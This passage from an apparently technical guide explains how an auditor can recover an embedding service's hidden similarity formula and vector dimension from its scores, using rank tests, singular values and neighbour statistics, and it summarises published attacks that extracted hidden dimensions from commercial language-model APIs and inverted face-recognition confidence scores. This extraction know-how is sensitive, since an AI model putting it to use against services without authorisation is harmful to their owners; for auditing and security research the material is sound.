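|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + cosine)/2 | 2*s* − 1 | 1, 0 and −0.5 | Rank 3 |
| 1/(2 − cosine) | 2 − 1/*s* | 1, 0 and −2 | Impossible, since no cosine is below −1 |
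| 1/(1 + distance²) | (3 − 1/*s*)/2 | 1, 0.5 and −0.5 | Rank 2 |

Only the correct formula restores the matrix in which the middle row is the sum of the other two. On real data, the auditor tries each formula on a table of more than a thousand texts. Noise prevents the rank from being exactly low, so the auditor computes the singular values of each resulting matrix and looks for one whose values fall sharply to the noise floor.

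The auditor doesn't need to try every row of the table of products, because many formulas have the same form. Plain cosine, cosine distance, squared distance and (1 + cosine)/2 are straight-line functions of the dot product when the vectors have length 1. Taking the reciprocal of the score turns both formulas that begin with "1/" into straight-line functions too, and squaring does the same for plain Euclidean distance. Three versions of the matrix therefore cover most cases: the scores as reported, their reciprocals and their squares. A dot-product score with separate formulas for positive and negative values needs a fourth version.

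If the vectors have unequal lengths, the squared distance also contains the two squared lengths:

$$|q-a|^2=|q|^2+|a|^2-2\,q\cdot a$$

The term |q|² is constant across each row and |a|² is constant down each column, so together they raise the rank by at most two. Subtracting each row's average and then each column's average removes both.

The rank test is poor at separating similar formulas. If the true formula is 1/(2 − cosine) and the auditor assumes 1/(1 + distance²), the recovered values are (1 + cosine)/2, which are all plausible cosines. The added constant raises the rank of the matrix by one, so a count of 385 where 384 would be expected might point to this mistake, if the noise is low enough for an exact count. An error of one hardly affects the dimension estimate because the common dimensions are far apart. The wrong formula matters more later, when the auditor compares recovered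 cosines with those of candidate models.

When the same texts serve as queries and documents and the system handles both sides alike, the auditor can also check the score matrix for negative eigenvalues. A matrix of dot products among one set of vectors can't have any, because each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the vectors along some direction. The impossible version in the example fails this check, since its eigenvalues are 3, 1 and −1.

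An auditor can sometimes tell a true distance from a squared one by using three texts. The auditor chooses unrelated texts A and C and joins them to make text B. Suppose A and C have a cosine of 0.10, and B has a cosine of 0.70 with each. The cosine distances, which for unit vectors are half the squared Euclidean distances, are 0.30 from A to B, 0.30 from B to C and 0.90 from A to C. The distance from A to C is therefore greater than the 0.60 total through B. This can't happen with Euclidean distances, which here are 0.77, 0.77 and 1.34. Scores that break this rule can't be plain Euclidean distances, but scores that satisfy it could still come from another metric.

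Undoing a conversion can also magnify the noise. Near a cosine of 0.80, the score 1/(1 + distance²) changes about as fast as the cosine, so errors stay about the same size. Near a cosine of 0.10, the score changes only a quarter as fast, so undoing the conversion makes errors four times as large, and a rounding error of 0.00003 in the score becomes an error of 0.00012 in the cosine.

The texts need to cover a wide range of similarities, because any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short stretch. For example, 1/(1 + distance²) stays within 0.004 of a straight line between cosines of 0.75 and 0.85. A table with paraphrases, related texts and unrelated texts shows the curve much more clearly.

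### Recovering cosine from face-recognition scores

Face-recognition services pose a similar problem. Their models turn photographs into vectors, usually of unit length, but commercial services return a confidence score and keep the formula secret. The security papers *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik et al., 2026) and *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Hwang et al., 2026) both convert Amazon Rekognition's confidence scores back to cosines.

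Both assume that confidence is a logistic function of the cosine, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The assumption is reasonable because developers build confidence scores in this way. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) fitted such a curve to the cosine distances of matching and non-matching pairs of photographs. With the confidence *c* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues recover the cosine as

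$$\cos=1-d_0+\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{L}{c-b}-1\right)$$

*L* sets the height of the curve, *b* its floor, *k* its steepness and *d*₀ its midpoint, measured as a cosine distance. The values are *L* = 0.99, *d*₀ = 0.75, *k* = −25 and *b* = 0.00004. A confidence of 50% corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.251, 80% to 0.307, 98% to 0.433 and 99% to 0.655.

Between confidence scores of 50% and 80%, the cosine changes by only 0.06, but between 98% and 99% it changes by 0.22. Small errors in a high confidence score therefore become large errors in the cosine. Above 99.004%, the formula gives no result because it takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the most similar pairs need separate treatment.

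The studies share two authors and are not independent tests of the conversion. Both took their coefficients from an earlier study that fitted them on a public set of face photographs. Kim and colleagues did not refit them, reasoning that their own face model was nearly identical to the one used before. They found that the old values still worked well enough for their purpose, even though Amazon had probably changed its model by then. They expected a better conversion to improve their results. Amazon's true cosines remain unknown, so neither study could measure the conversion error directly.

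Fitting the curve this way requires a substitute model whose cosines resemble the hidden model's. That is a bigger assumption for text, where two good models can give the same pair very different cosines. The rank test doesn't need a substitute model. If the curve is logistic and runs from 0 to 1, the logarithm of *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the score, is a straight-line function of the cosine, whatever the steepness and midpoint. An auditor can therefore transform every score this way and check the rank without fitting anything. If the curve has a different ceiling or floor, the auditor only has to vary those two values until the rank is lowest.

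### Choosing a formula

The auditor should apply the table below only after checking for prefixes, chunking and a reranker. Hybrid search often makes it impossible to tell which metric is in use. Azure AI Search, for instance, replaces the similarity with a score based on each document's rank in several result lists. The system's owner may still be able to supply the original value, since Microsoft's *SingleVectorFieldResult interface* has separate fields for the vector similarity and the converted score.

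| Observation | Conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-scores are 1 and some scores are clearly negative | Cosine, or dot product of unit-length vectors | Nothing that affects the scores |
| Self-scores are 1, no scores are negative, and the reported matrix has low rank | Cosine, possibly after a straight-line conversion | The slope and constant of the conversion |
| Self-scores are 1 and only the reciprocals have low rank | 1/(2 − cosine) or 1/(1 + distance²) | Which of the two, unless one gives impossible cosines |
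| Self-scores are 0 and the reported matrix has low rank | Cosine distance or squared distance | A factor of two, if the vectors have length 1 |
| Self-scores are 0 and only the squares have low rank | Euclidean distance | Whether the vectors have length 1, unless a distance exceeds 2 |
| Self-scores are 2 | 1 + cosine, or an inner-product score for unit-length vectors | Which of the two, unless some cosines are clearly negative |
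| Self-scores vary and swapping two texts changes nothing | Dot product of vectors with unequal lengths | Whether the system adds a constant |
| Self-scores vary and swaps change scores by the ratio of the self-scores | Dot product with one side scaled to length 1 | Nothing that affects the scores |
| Scores depend on the other results or on positions in a list | Cannot be determined | The owner may have the original similarities |
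| Scores are available only for a few close matches | Cannot be determined | More varied pairs might show the curve |
| No conversion gives a low rank | Cannot be determined | The system may use a cross-encoder or an unlisted formula, or the matrix may be too small |

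## Finding the dimension from the rank of the score matrix

The auditor can find the dimension, *d*, by converting the scores back to cosines or dot products and counting the linearly independent rows of the score matrix. With exact scores, the count never exceeds *d*, and it reaches *d* when the texts are varied. In practice, systems round their scores and models use some directions much less than others, so the count can be too low.

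### Why the rank cannot exceed the dimension

A query's dot product with a document is the sum of *d* products, one for each coordinate. The query's whole row of scores is therefore

$$\text{row}_i = q_{i1}\,c_1 + q_{i2}\,c_2 + \dots + q_{id}\,c_d$$

where $q_{i1}$ is the query's first coordinate, $c_1$ is the list of all the documents' first coordinates, and so on. Every query mixes the same *d* lists in different proportions, so at most *d* rows can be independent. Razeghi and Rahimi (2026), in *ScoreShield*, state the limit for the cosines among *n* stored texts: the rank is at most *n* or *d*, whichever is smaller. It reaches *d* only if the queries and the documents both vary in all *d* directions.

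Scaling the scores and adding a constant can raise the maximum rank to *d* + 1. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) proves that the maximum for squared distances is *d* + 2. *A Remark on the Manhattan Distance Matrix of a Rectangular Grid* (2012) states that the matrix of squared distances among one set of points always has a rank one or two higher than the number of dimensions the points span. A measured rank of 385 or 386 therefore suggests 384 dimensions.

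Subtracting the row and column averages removes the excess, but it can also remove one dimension too many. Many language models end with layer normalization, which subtracts each vector's average coordinate. Carlini and colleagues found that the count for such models fell by one when they subtracted the average output. An embedding model with the same final step could show the same effect if its system reports dot products without scaling the vectors to length 1. Counting both before and after the subtraction is therefore worthwhile.

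The limit also assumes one vector per text. Late-interaction models such as ColBERT keep a vector for every token, find the best-matching document vector for each query vector, and add up the scores of these matches. Choosing the best match is not linear, so the rank can far exceed the length of the vectors. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) constructs collections where a model with one vector per text would need an enormous dimension to reproduce such scores even approximately. These examples are worst cases, but a matrix whose rank keeps growing may come from either a late-interaction model or a cross-encoder.

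### Counting with singular values

Small errors in the scores make every row independent, so the auditor has to judge the rank by the singular values. In the earlier example of three vectors at 0°, 60° and 120°, the middle row of cosines is the sum of the other two. The singular values are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the rank is 2. If the system reported 0.51 instead of 0.50 for the first two texts, the middle row would no longer equal that sum, and the exact rank would be 3. The singular values would be about 1.51, 1.50 and 0.007. The last is more than 200 times smaller than the second, so the auditor could still easily tell that there are two real dimensions.

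The auditor looks for the same kind of drop in a large matrix:

1. Collect scores for more queries and more documents than the largest dimension the model might have, and undo any conversion.
2. Subtract each row's average, then each column's average.
3. Compute the singular values and sort them from largest to smallest. An ordinary laptop can do this for a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix.
4. Divide each value by the next. The position of the largest ratio is the estimate of the dimension.
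5. Repeat the count with fewer texts and check that it stays the same.

Step 2 subtracts the averages to remove a direction that all the embeddings share, which in some models gives even unrelated texts a high cosine. If the average cosine in a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix is 0.70, the first singular value is about 2,000 × 0.70 = 1,400. For a model with 768 dimensions, the other real singular values average about 0.8, and rounding to four decimals produces noise values below 0.003. Without this step, the largest ratio between consecutive values is between the first and the second, and a program that looks for it would report one dimension.

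Other strong directions can cause the same mistake. *AI-Augmented Statistical Network Estimation with Proxy Gene Embeddings* (2026) applied a ratio test to vectors that describe genes. The ratios were large only among the first few singular values, and the study used 8 as its working dimension, although the vectors were much longer. Eight dimensions summarize the main patterns reasonably well, but that number is little help in estimating the vectors' length. An auditor should ignore any drop that ends well above the noise.

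Using many more texts than dimensions also helps. For 1,024-dimensional vectors that point in random directions, random-matrix theory predicts that the smallest real singular value is about 0.03 with 1,200 texts on each side and about 0.3 with 2,000. The noise hardly changes, so the drop from the real singular values to the noise is roughly ten times larger with the larger matrix. Finlayson and colleagues recommend collecting about 1,000 more rows than the dimension.

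The size of the document collection matters much less. Krauthgamer and Sasson, in *Property testing of data dimensionality*, proved that a random block of a matrix is enough to test whether the whole matrix has rank *d* or less, though the test may miss a matrix that could be brought down to rank *d* by changing a small share of its cells. The block's size depends on *d* and that share but not on the size of the matrix, and the same holds for matrices of Euclidean distances. They also proved that no test of fixed size works for points that only nearly fit into *d* dimensions. Rounded scores resemble this harder case, so the count describes the texts the auditor tried and is only suggestive for the rest of the collection.

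### What happened with language models

The method comes from 2024 work on language models, in which each row of the matrix holds one prompt's scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues tested it on six open models.

| Model | True dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1600 | 1599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2048 | 2047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4096 | 4096 |
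| LLaMA 7B | 4096 | 4096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8192 | 8192 |

With fewer than 2,048 prompts, the Pythia-1.4B matrix had as many substantial singular values as prompts. Prompts beyond 2,048 added no more substantial values, and the largest ratio between consecutive singular values came after the 2,047th.

The result for GPT-2 Small has a different cause. When the team examined the model's internal vectors for 10,000 prompts, they found only 757 directions at the default precision. At 64-bit precision they found all 768, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. An embedding model with a few very weak directions would produce a similar undercount.

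The team also tested five commercial OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that every estimate was exactly right. Finding the dimension cost about $1 for ada and $200 to $800 for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. The team did not publish the dimensions of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo less directly, at about 4,096. Their method had given exact results for open Pythia models with dimensions from 512 to 1,024. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper bound on the dimension, because each corrupted output can raise the rank by one. A model with 4,096 dimensions and 504 corrupted outputs would appear to have 4,600 dimensions. They chose 4,096 because developers usually set the dimension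 to a power of two.

OpenAI's service also returned slightly different outputs for the same prompt, apparently because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues had to work out which copy had produced each answer before they could combine answers into a row. An auditor who needs several requests to fill a row of similarity scores faces the same risk. If the query's vector changes between requests, the combined row may be linearly independent of the others and can raise the measured rank.

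OpenAI and Google restricted their services after these attacks. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed a service that returns only the log-probability of each token it generates. Their method, NightVision, sends the same prompts many times and keeps a set of tokens that have appeared for every prompt in a large group. The log-probabilities of these tokens form a complete matrix, but the set must contain more tokens than the model has dimensions.

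On 32 open models, NightVision's average error was 23%. Its estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. To get within 30% of the true dimension, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier attack would have needed. The singular values declined too gradually for the largest-ratio rule, so the team looked for a bend in the curve and rounded the result to a multiple of 128.

The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, but the search for the bend was still far below that number when the budget ran out. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an estimate from such incomplete data is only a lower bound. Incomplete or noisy similarity scores can cause the same problem.

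### How rounding hides the drop

Suppose the auditor has *n* queries and *m* documents, and the model's unit-length vectors spread evenly over all *d* directions. The average squared cosine is then 1/*d*, so the squared scores in the whole matrix add up to *nm*/*d*. The squares of the singular values have the same total. Sharing it equally among *d* values gives

$$\text{each real singular value}=\sqrt{\frac{nm}{d^2}}=\frac{\sqrt{nm}}{d}$$

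With 2,000 queries, 2,000 documents and 768 dimensions, this is 2,000/768, or about 2.6.

Random errors also produce singular values. If the errors in different cells are independent and have standard deviation *u*, the noise floor, nearly all these values stay below a ceiling that Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, use in their analysis:

$$\text{noise ceiling}=(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m})\,u$$

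Rounding to four decimals gives *u* ≈ 0.000029. The square root of 2,000 is about 44.7, so the ceiling is 2 × 44.7 × 0.000029, or about 0.0026. The ceiling becomes ten times higher with each decimal place removed.

| Decimals in the score | Noise ceiling | Real values compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0026 | 1,000 times higher |
| 3 | 0.026 | 100 times higher |
| 2 | 0.26 | 10 times higher |

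If the vectors were spread perfectly evenly, the drop would still be visible at two decimals. Random directions are slightly less even, so the real singular values would run from about 0.6 to 5, and at two decimals the smallest would be only about two and a half times the ceiling.

Adding more texts helps slowly. Doubling both the queries and the documents doubles the real singular values and raises the noise ceiling by a factor of 1.4. The auditor therefore has to collect four times as many scores to improve the ratio of the real singular values to the noise ceiling by a factor of 1.4. Making up for one lost decimal place would take 100 times as many queries and 100 times as many documents.

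When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the threshold for a square matrix at 2.858 times the median singular value. Their analysis assumes that the rank is small compared with the size of the matrix. If the auditor has 1,200 texts on each side and the model has 768 dimensions, the median singular value comes from the signal rather than the noise, and this threshold could discard most of the real dimensions. The noise floor from repeated requests is a safer starting point.

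Some errors do not raise the rank. If one request returns a whole row and the server computes a slightly different query vector, the row is still a mixture of the same *d* lists. Compressing the documents does not raise the rank either if the system computes their scores as exact dot products, because each compressed document still stands for a vector with *d* coordinates. Errors that vary from cell to cell, such as rounding, do raise the rank. Requesting pairs one at a time can add more of these errors, because the system may recompute the query's vector for every cell.

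### Why real models are harder

Real models do not use all their directions equally. If a direction accounts for a share λ of the vectors' average squared length, and queries and documents are spread in the same way, its singular value is

$$\sqrt{nm}\;\lambda$$

An even share of 1/768 again gives a singular value of 2.6. If the coordinates along one direction are about 32 times smaller than in an even model, their squares are about 1,000 times smaller, so the singular value falls to 0.0026. That is the noise ceiling when scores are rounded to four decimals, so the direction can't be distinguished from noise.

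An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions, the second-strongest direction has a quarter of the strongest one's share, the third has a ninth, and so on. With the same 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, the number of directions above the noise ceiling would be:

- 686 with four decimals
- 217 with three decimals
- 68 with two decimals

None of these counts is close to a sharp drop, because the real values decrease gradually to the level of the noise. If the errors were only about 0.0000001, as they might be for unrounded 32-bit scores, the ceiling would be about 0.000009. The 768th singular value would be 0.002, more than 200 times higher, so the drop would be obvious.

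A drop at 768 is therefore good evidence that the model has 768 dimensions, while a gradual slide that reaches the noise at 686 shows only that it has at least about 686.

Jayaram and colleagues make this limit precise. For any error ε, they define a matrix's approximate rank as the lowest rank of any matrix that matches every cell to within ε. They prove that this is also the smallest dimension in which one vector per text can reproduce all the scores to within ε. For scores rounded to four decimals, ε is 0.00005. A model with fewer dimensions than the approximate rank cannot have produced the scores, but rounded scores alone never rule out a model with more. Choosing between 686 and 768 therefore requires outside knowledge, such as which dimensions developers commonly use.

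To check a result, the auditor can send the same texts through an open model of known dimension and round its scores the same way. If the count for that model is also too low, the texts or the rounding are probably responsible. A correct count supports the result, but the hidden model's count may still be too low if some of its directions are weaker than the open model's.

### Why short result lists are not enough

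Many search systems return only the *k* best documents for each query. A list of *k* scores gives *k* equations for the query's vector:

$$q\cdot a_1=s_1,\quad q\cdot a_2=s_2,\quad \dots,\quad q\cdot a_k=s_k$$

We can assign each document a random vector with *k* coordinates. The query then has *k* unknown coordinates and *k* equations, which have exactly one solution because random vectors are almost never linearly dependent. The same procedure works for every other query, so a *k*-dimensional model can reproduce every score the auditor has seen, whatever the true dimension is.

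For example, with lists of two scores, the auditor could assign the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two documents. If a query scores 0.5 and 0.3 against them, the query vector (0.5, 0.3) matches both scores exactly. Only a third score for the same query could contradict this fit. If the third document had the vector (1, 1), its score would have to be 0.8.

*Deterministic Conditions for Subspace Identifiability from Incomplete Sampling* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2014) makes the same point in general form. A list constrains a *d*-dimensional space only if it has more than *d* scores, and a list with *d* + 1 scores supplies one constraint. Lists of 50 scores therefore cannot show that a model has more than 50 dimensions. Knowing that the vectors have length 1 adds only one equation per query, so by the same count it moves the limit by about one.

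More queries don't help, because each one brings new unknowns. A matrix of rank *d* with *n* queries and *m* documents has

$$d\,(n+m-d)$$

free numbers, the figure that Ashraphijuo, Wang and Aggarwal (2017), in *Rank Determination for Low-Rank Data Completion*, use in their analysis. Each new query adds *d* of them. If *d* is 768 and the system returns 50 scores, every query adds 768 unknowns and only 50 equations.

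Longer lists can be enough even if they leave gaps in the matrix. Ashraphijuo and colleagues proved that the rank can be recovered with high probability if each query has scores for at least 2*d* randomly chosen documents and the matrix is large enough. For *d* = 768, their proof requires at least 1,536 scores per query, at least 4,608 documents and nearly three million queries. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the team's simulations a standard algorithm usually led to the right rank. But a search system returns the best matches rather than a random sample, so neither result applies to it directly.

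If the system can filter a search to chosen documents, a simpler solution is to divide 1,200 documents into 24 groups of 50 and send every query once for each group. This takes 28,800 requests instead of 1,200 but fills the whole matrix. The method works only if a document's score does not depend on the other results.

### When the count differs from the model's full dimension

Even a sharp drop shows only how many directions the compared vectors use. Developers train some models so that the first part of each vector works well on its own, and an operator can save storage by keeping only the first 256 of 1,024 coordinates, for example. The score matrix then has a rank of 256. Scaling the shortened vectors to length 1 doesn't change the rank, because it only multiplies each row and column by a nonzero constant. The rank alone is therefore not enough to distinguish this system from one whose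 model produces 256 coordinates.

A low count is therefore weak evidence against a model with more dimensions, but a high count is much stronger evidence against one with fewer. For example, clean scores with a rank of 1,024 cannot have come from a model that gives each text a single 768-dimensional vector.

Padding vectors with zeros does not change the scores. A database that requires 1,024 coordinates might add 256 zeros to each vector from a 768-dimensional model. In the three-dimensional example from the beginning, adding one zero would turn the query (1, 2, 2) into (1, 2, 2, 0) and the recovery instructions (2, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 2, 0). Their dot product would still be 8, and their lengths and distance would stay the same. The auditor would find the model's dimension of 768 and could not tell that the database stores longer vectors.

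Texts with too little variety also lower the count. If the auditor makes 2,000 queries by changing a word or two in each of 300 sentences, the matrix may have about 300 strong patterns and many that are too weak to detect. Repeating the count with fewer texts can reveal this problem. If 1,000 texts give a count of 610 and 2,000 give 735, the count is still growing and 735 is only a lower bound. If both matrices instead show a sharp drop at 768, the texts are probably varied enough. A count equal to the number of queries or documents does not reveal the model's dimension, because the matrix's rank cannot exceed either number.

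### One-bit vectors

Some systems keep only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit instead of the usual 32. With +1 for positive and −1 for negative, every vector has length √*d*. If two vectors differ in *b* places, the matching places contribute *d* − *b* to the dot product and the others contribute −*b*. Dividing by the two lengths gives

$$\cos=\frac{(d-b)-b}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d}}=1-\frac{2b}{d}$$

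Because *b* is a whole number, the cosine can change only in steps of 2/*d*. For 768 dimensions the step is about 0.0026. Two vectors that differ in 100 places have a cosine of 0.7396, and one more difference lowers it to 0.7370. If a system reports (1 + cosine)/2 instead, the step is 1/*d*.

The auditor doesn't need a full matrix in this case. A single gap of 0.0026 between four-decimal scores suggests a dimension somewhere between 740 and 800. To narrow this down, the auditor tries each possible *d* and calculates

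$$b=\frac{d\,(1-\cos)}{2}$$

for every score. The correct dimension gives whole numbers, apart from small rounding errors. At four decimals those errors are at most 0.02 for *d* = 768, so a wrong dimension passes for a typical score only about 4% of the time. Twenty varied scores are usually enough to rule it out. Multiples of the correct dimension also pass, so the auditor should choose the smallest one that fits.

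If scores are rounded to three decimals, the method needs more of them, and with two decimals it fails for 768 dimensions because the rounding step is larger than the gap between adjacent cosine values. It also fails if the system reduces only the document vectors to one bit per dimension and keeps the query at full precision, because the cosines are then no longer evenly spaced. The rank of the score matrix still cannot exceed *d*, so the auditor can go back to counting singular values.

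## Estimating dimension from few scores or from order alone

A full score matrix can take more than a million requests, and many systems never return enough scores to fill one. Several methods need far less data. Most score-based ones measure the effective dimension, the number of directions a model uses substantially, which is usually far below *d*. Methods that use only the order of results can reveal *d* itself under some conditions, but they need much longer lists than search services return.

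### The spread of random cosines

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their cosine is close to 0. To see how close, rotate the space until the document's vector is (1, 0, …, 0), which leaves the cosine unchanged. The cosine is now simply the query's first coordinate. The squares of the query's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosines therefore have a mean of 0 and

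$$\text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If embedding models produced random directions, the standard deviation of cosine similarity would be 0.051 for 384 dimensions, 0.036 for 768 and 0.031 for 1,024. Scores from 200 independent pairs of texts would then give the standard deviation to within about 5%. The values for 768 and 1,024 dimensions differ by 15%, so a few hundred scores, rather than a million, could be enough to tell them apart.

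The rule fails because many trained models place their vectors in a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, a sentence-embedding model, and much higher averages for DeBERTa, a general language model. Part of that similarity probably comes from the texts, since the study was about sorting invoices. An auditor who used 0.4 as the standard deviation would conclude that the model has about six dimensions.

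Subtracting the average cosine first does not solve the problem. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions gives every text a vector that is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part is the same for all texts and has a squared length of 0.75. The other points in a random direction and has a squared length of 0.25. The cosines then average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.036, or 0.009. The rule gives 1.8 dimensions if the auditor uses the typical cosine of 0.75, and about 12,000 with the spread around it.

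Knowing how a model was trained is not enough to tell whether its vectors crowd together. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined nineteen models and classed nine as crowded. The nine included E5-Mistral, which was trained to produce useful cosines. Multilingual BERT had no such training but was classed as well spread. That label is loose, since it only means that no single coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance, while an equal share among 768 coordinates would be 0.13%. An outsider can't run this check on similarity scores, because rotating the vectors changes the result but leaves the scores the same.

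### What the participation ratio measures

The participation ratio is a common measure of effective dimension. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of squared length that the vectors have along each independent direction, it is

$$PR=\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots}$$

If two directions have equal variance, the participation ratio is 2. If one has 90% of the variance and the other 10%, the ratio is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. The ratio can never exceed the rank. A very weak extra direction raises the rank by one but barely changes the ratio, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains.

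An auditor can compute it from cosines alone. For *n* texts with unit-length vectors, the λs are the eigenvalues of the *n* × *n* table of cosines. They add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is *n* because every self-score is 1. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared cosines, which is *n*² times the average squared cosine. Dividing *n*² by this sum gives

$$PR=\frac{1}{\text{mean}(\cos^2)}$$

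For random directions, the average squared cosine is 1/*d*, so the participation ratio is *d*. The rule about standard deviations therefore gives the participation ratio, which equals *d* only when the embeddings are spread equally across all directions.

If the average cosine is 0.75, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.75² ≈ 1.8, whether the model has 384 dimensions or 4,096. Variation around that average lowers the ratio further, because it raises the average squared cosine.

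Subtracting the averages first (centring) removes the part that all the texts share, as it does when counting singular values. In the invented 768-dimensional model above, the centred participation ratio would be 767, because the shared part takes up one dimension. If the remaining directions have unequal shares, the ratio can be far lower. For the shares used earlier to illustrate rounding (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), it is 2.5 whether the model has 384, 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

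### Correcting for a small sample

The participation ratio also depends on the number of texts. A table with 100 texts has 10,000 cells, and 100 of them are self-scores of 1. These raise the average squared cosine and lower the estimate. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the formula above gives:

| Texts | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 435 |
| 10,000 | 713 |

Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over terms that involve different texts. For uncentred cosines, the auditor leaves out the self-scores. The centred version also needs averages of products such as cos(A, B) × cos(C, D), so it requires at least four texts. The full method makes a second correction for recordings that cover only some of a brain's neurons. The auditor doesn't need this correction because each similarity score already includes every coordinate.

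The corrected estimate was close to the true value of 50 on synthetic data across a wide range of sample sizes. The team also applied it to Llama 3, a language model with 4,096-dimensional internal vectors, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only 48 sentences per language, the ordinary participation ratio fell well below its value for the full set, while the corrected one stayed about the same.

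Chun and colleagues generated the synthetic data with equal variance in all 50 directions, which is why the estimate matched the number of dimensions. On a real embedding model, the correction gives a better estimate of the effective dimension, which may still be far below *d*. Its main advantage for an auditor is that rounding the scores hardly affects the estimate. Rounding to two decimals adds about 0.000008 to the average squared cosine, which is about 0.0013 for random directions in 768 dimensions.

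### Distances to the two nearest neighbours

A method called TwoNN needs only two distances per text, so even a short result list may be enough. It compares the distance to a text's nearest neighbour with the distance to its second-nearest. In a space with *D* dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance to the power *D*. With more dimensions, the second neighbour is therefore only slightly farther away than the first. The median ratio of the two distances is

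$$2^{1/D}$$

which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.017 for 42. If the nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.68, a ratio of 1.017 puts the second at about 0.67, so scores with two decimals are too coarse.

In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) applied TwoNN to embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. They embedded the texts once with each model's query prompt and once with its document prompt.

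| Model | True dimension | Estimate, query prompt | Estimate, document prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 384 | 41.6 | 37.6 |
| nomic | 768 | 34.7 | 33.8 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 42.4 | 38.5 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 31.9 | 35.9 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 4,096 | 81.4 | 35.1 |

The estimates for E5-small and E5-large are almost identical, although E5-large has more than twice as many dimensions. For SFR-Embedding-2, changing the prompt changes the estimate more than switching models does in most of the table, and clustering prompts lower it to 16.3. TwoNN measures how many ways a text's close neighbours can differ from it, which depends on the texts and the prompt as well as the model. Chun and colleagues also found that noise makes TwoNN's estimates too high.

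### Predicting held-out scores

Another approach is to hide some of the scores and find the number of dimensions that predicts them best. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for symmetric tables of similarities. For each candidate rank *r*, the method gives every item *r* non-negative numbers whose dot products match the visible scores, then uses them to predict the hidden ones. The predictions get worse if *r* is too small to capture real patterns or so large that the numbers fit noise.

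Choosing the hidden scores at random can lead to the wrong rank. If a table has rank *r*, enough visible scores determine the rest, so the hidden scores no longer provide an independent test. Without noise, the prediction error is zero at the true rank and at every higher rank. Mahner and colleagues avoid this by discarding part of the table before they choose which scores to hide. In simulations, their method found the true rank more accurately than two standard methods.

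The method still needs a lot of data to find a large dimension. In one pattern that the team analysed, the visible scores determine the rest once there are

$$nr-\frac{r(r+1)}{2}$$

of them for *n* items, not counting self-scores. For 2,000 texts and 768 dimensions, that is about 1.24 million scores, or 62% of all pairs. With far fewer scores, many different 768-dimensional models would fit equally well. The method also assumes that scores are missing at random, which is not true of top-k results.

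The rank that predicts best can also be far below *d*. CLIP ViT-L/14 turns images into vectors with hundreds of coordinates, but the method selected 40 dimensions, which reproduced 88% of the variation in similarities among 1,854 images. CLIP's coordinates can be negative, so the team first converted distances to non-negative similarities with a nonlinear formula. This conversion changes the rank, so 40 would not estimate the number of coordinates even if every score were exact.

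### Rankings without scores

The order of the results also contains information about the dimension. In a one-dimensional model, the documents lie along a line, and the results for any query can only run forwards or backwards along it. A third order of the same documents would prove that the model has at least two dimensions. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven items in three dimensions, where only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur.

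In principle, an auditor could look for the smallest model that produces every observed order. The paper proves that finding such a model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Even with 128 items and 64 dimensions, the team generally failed to fit more than 50 rankings.

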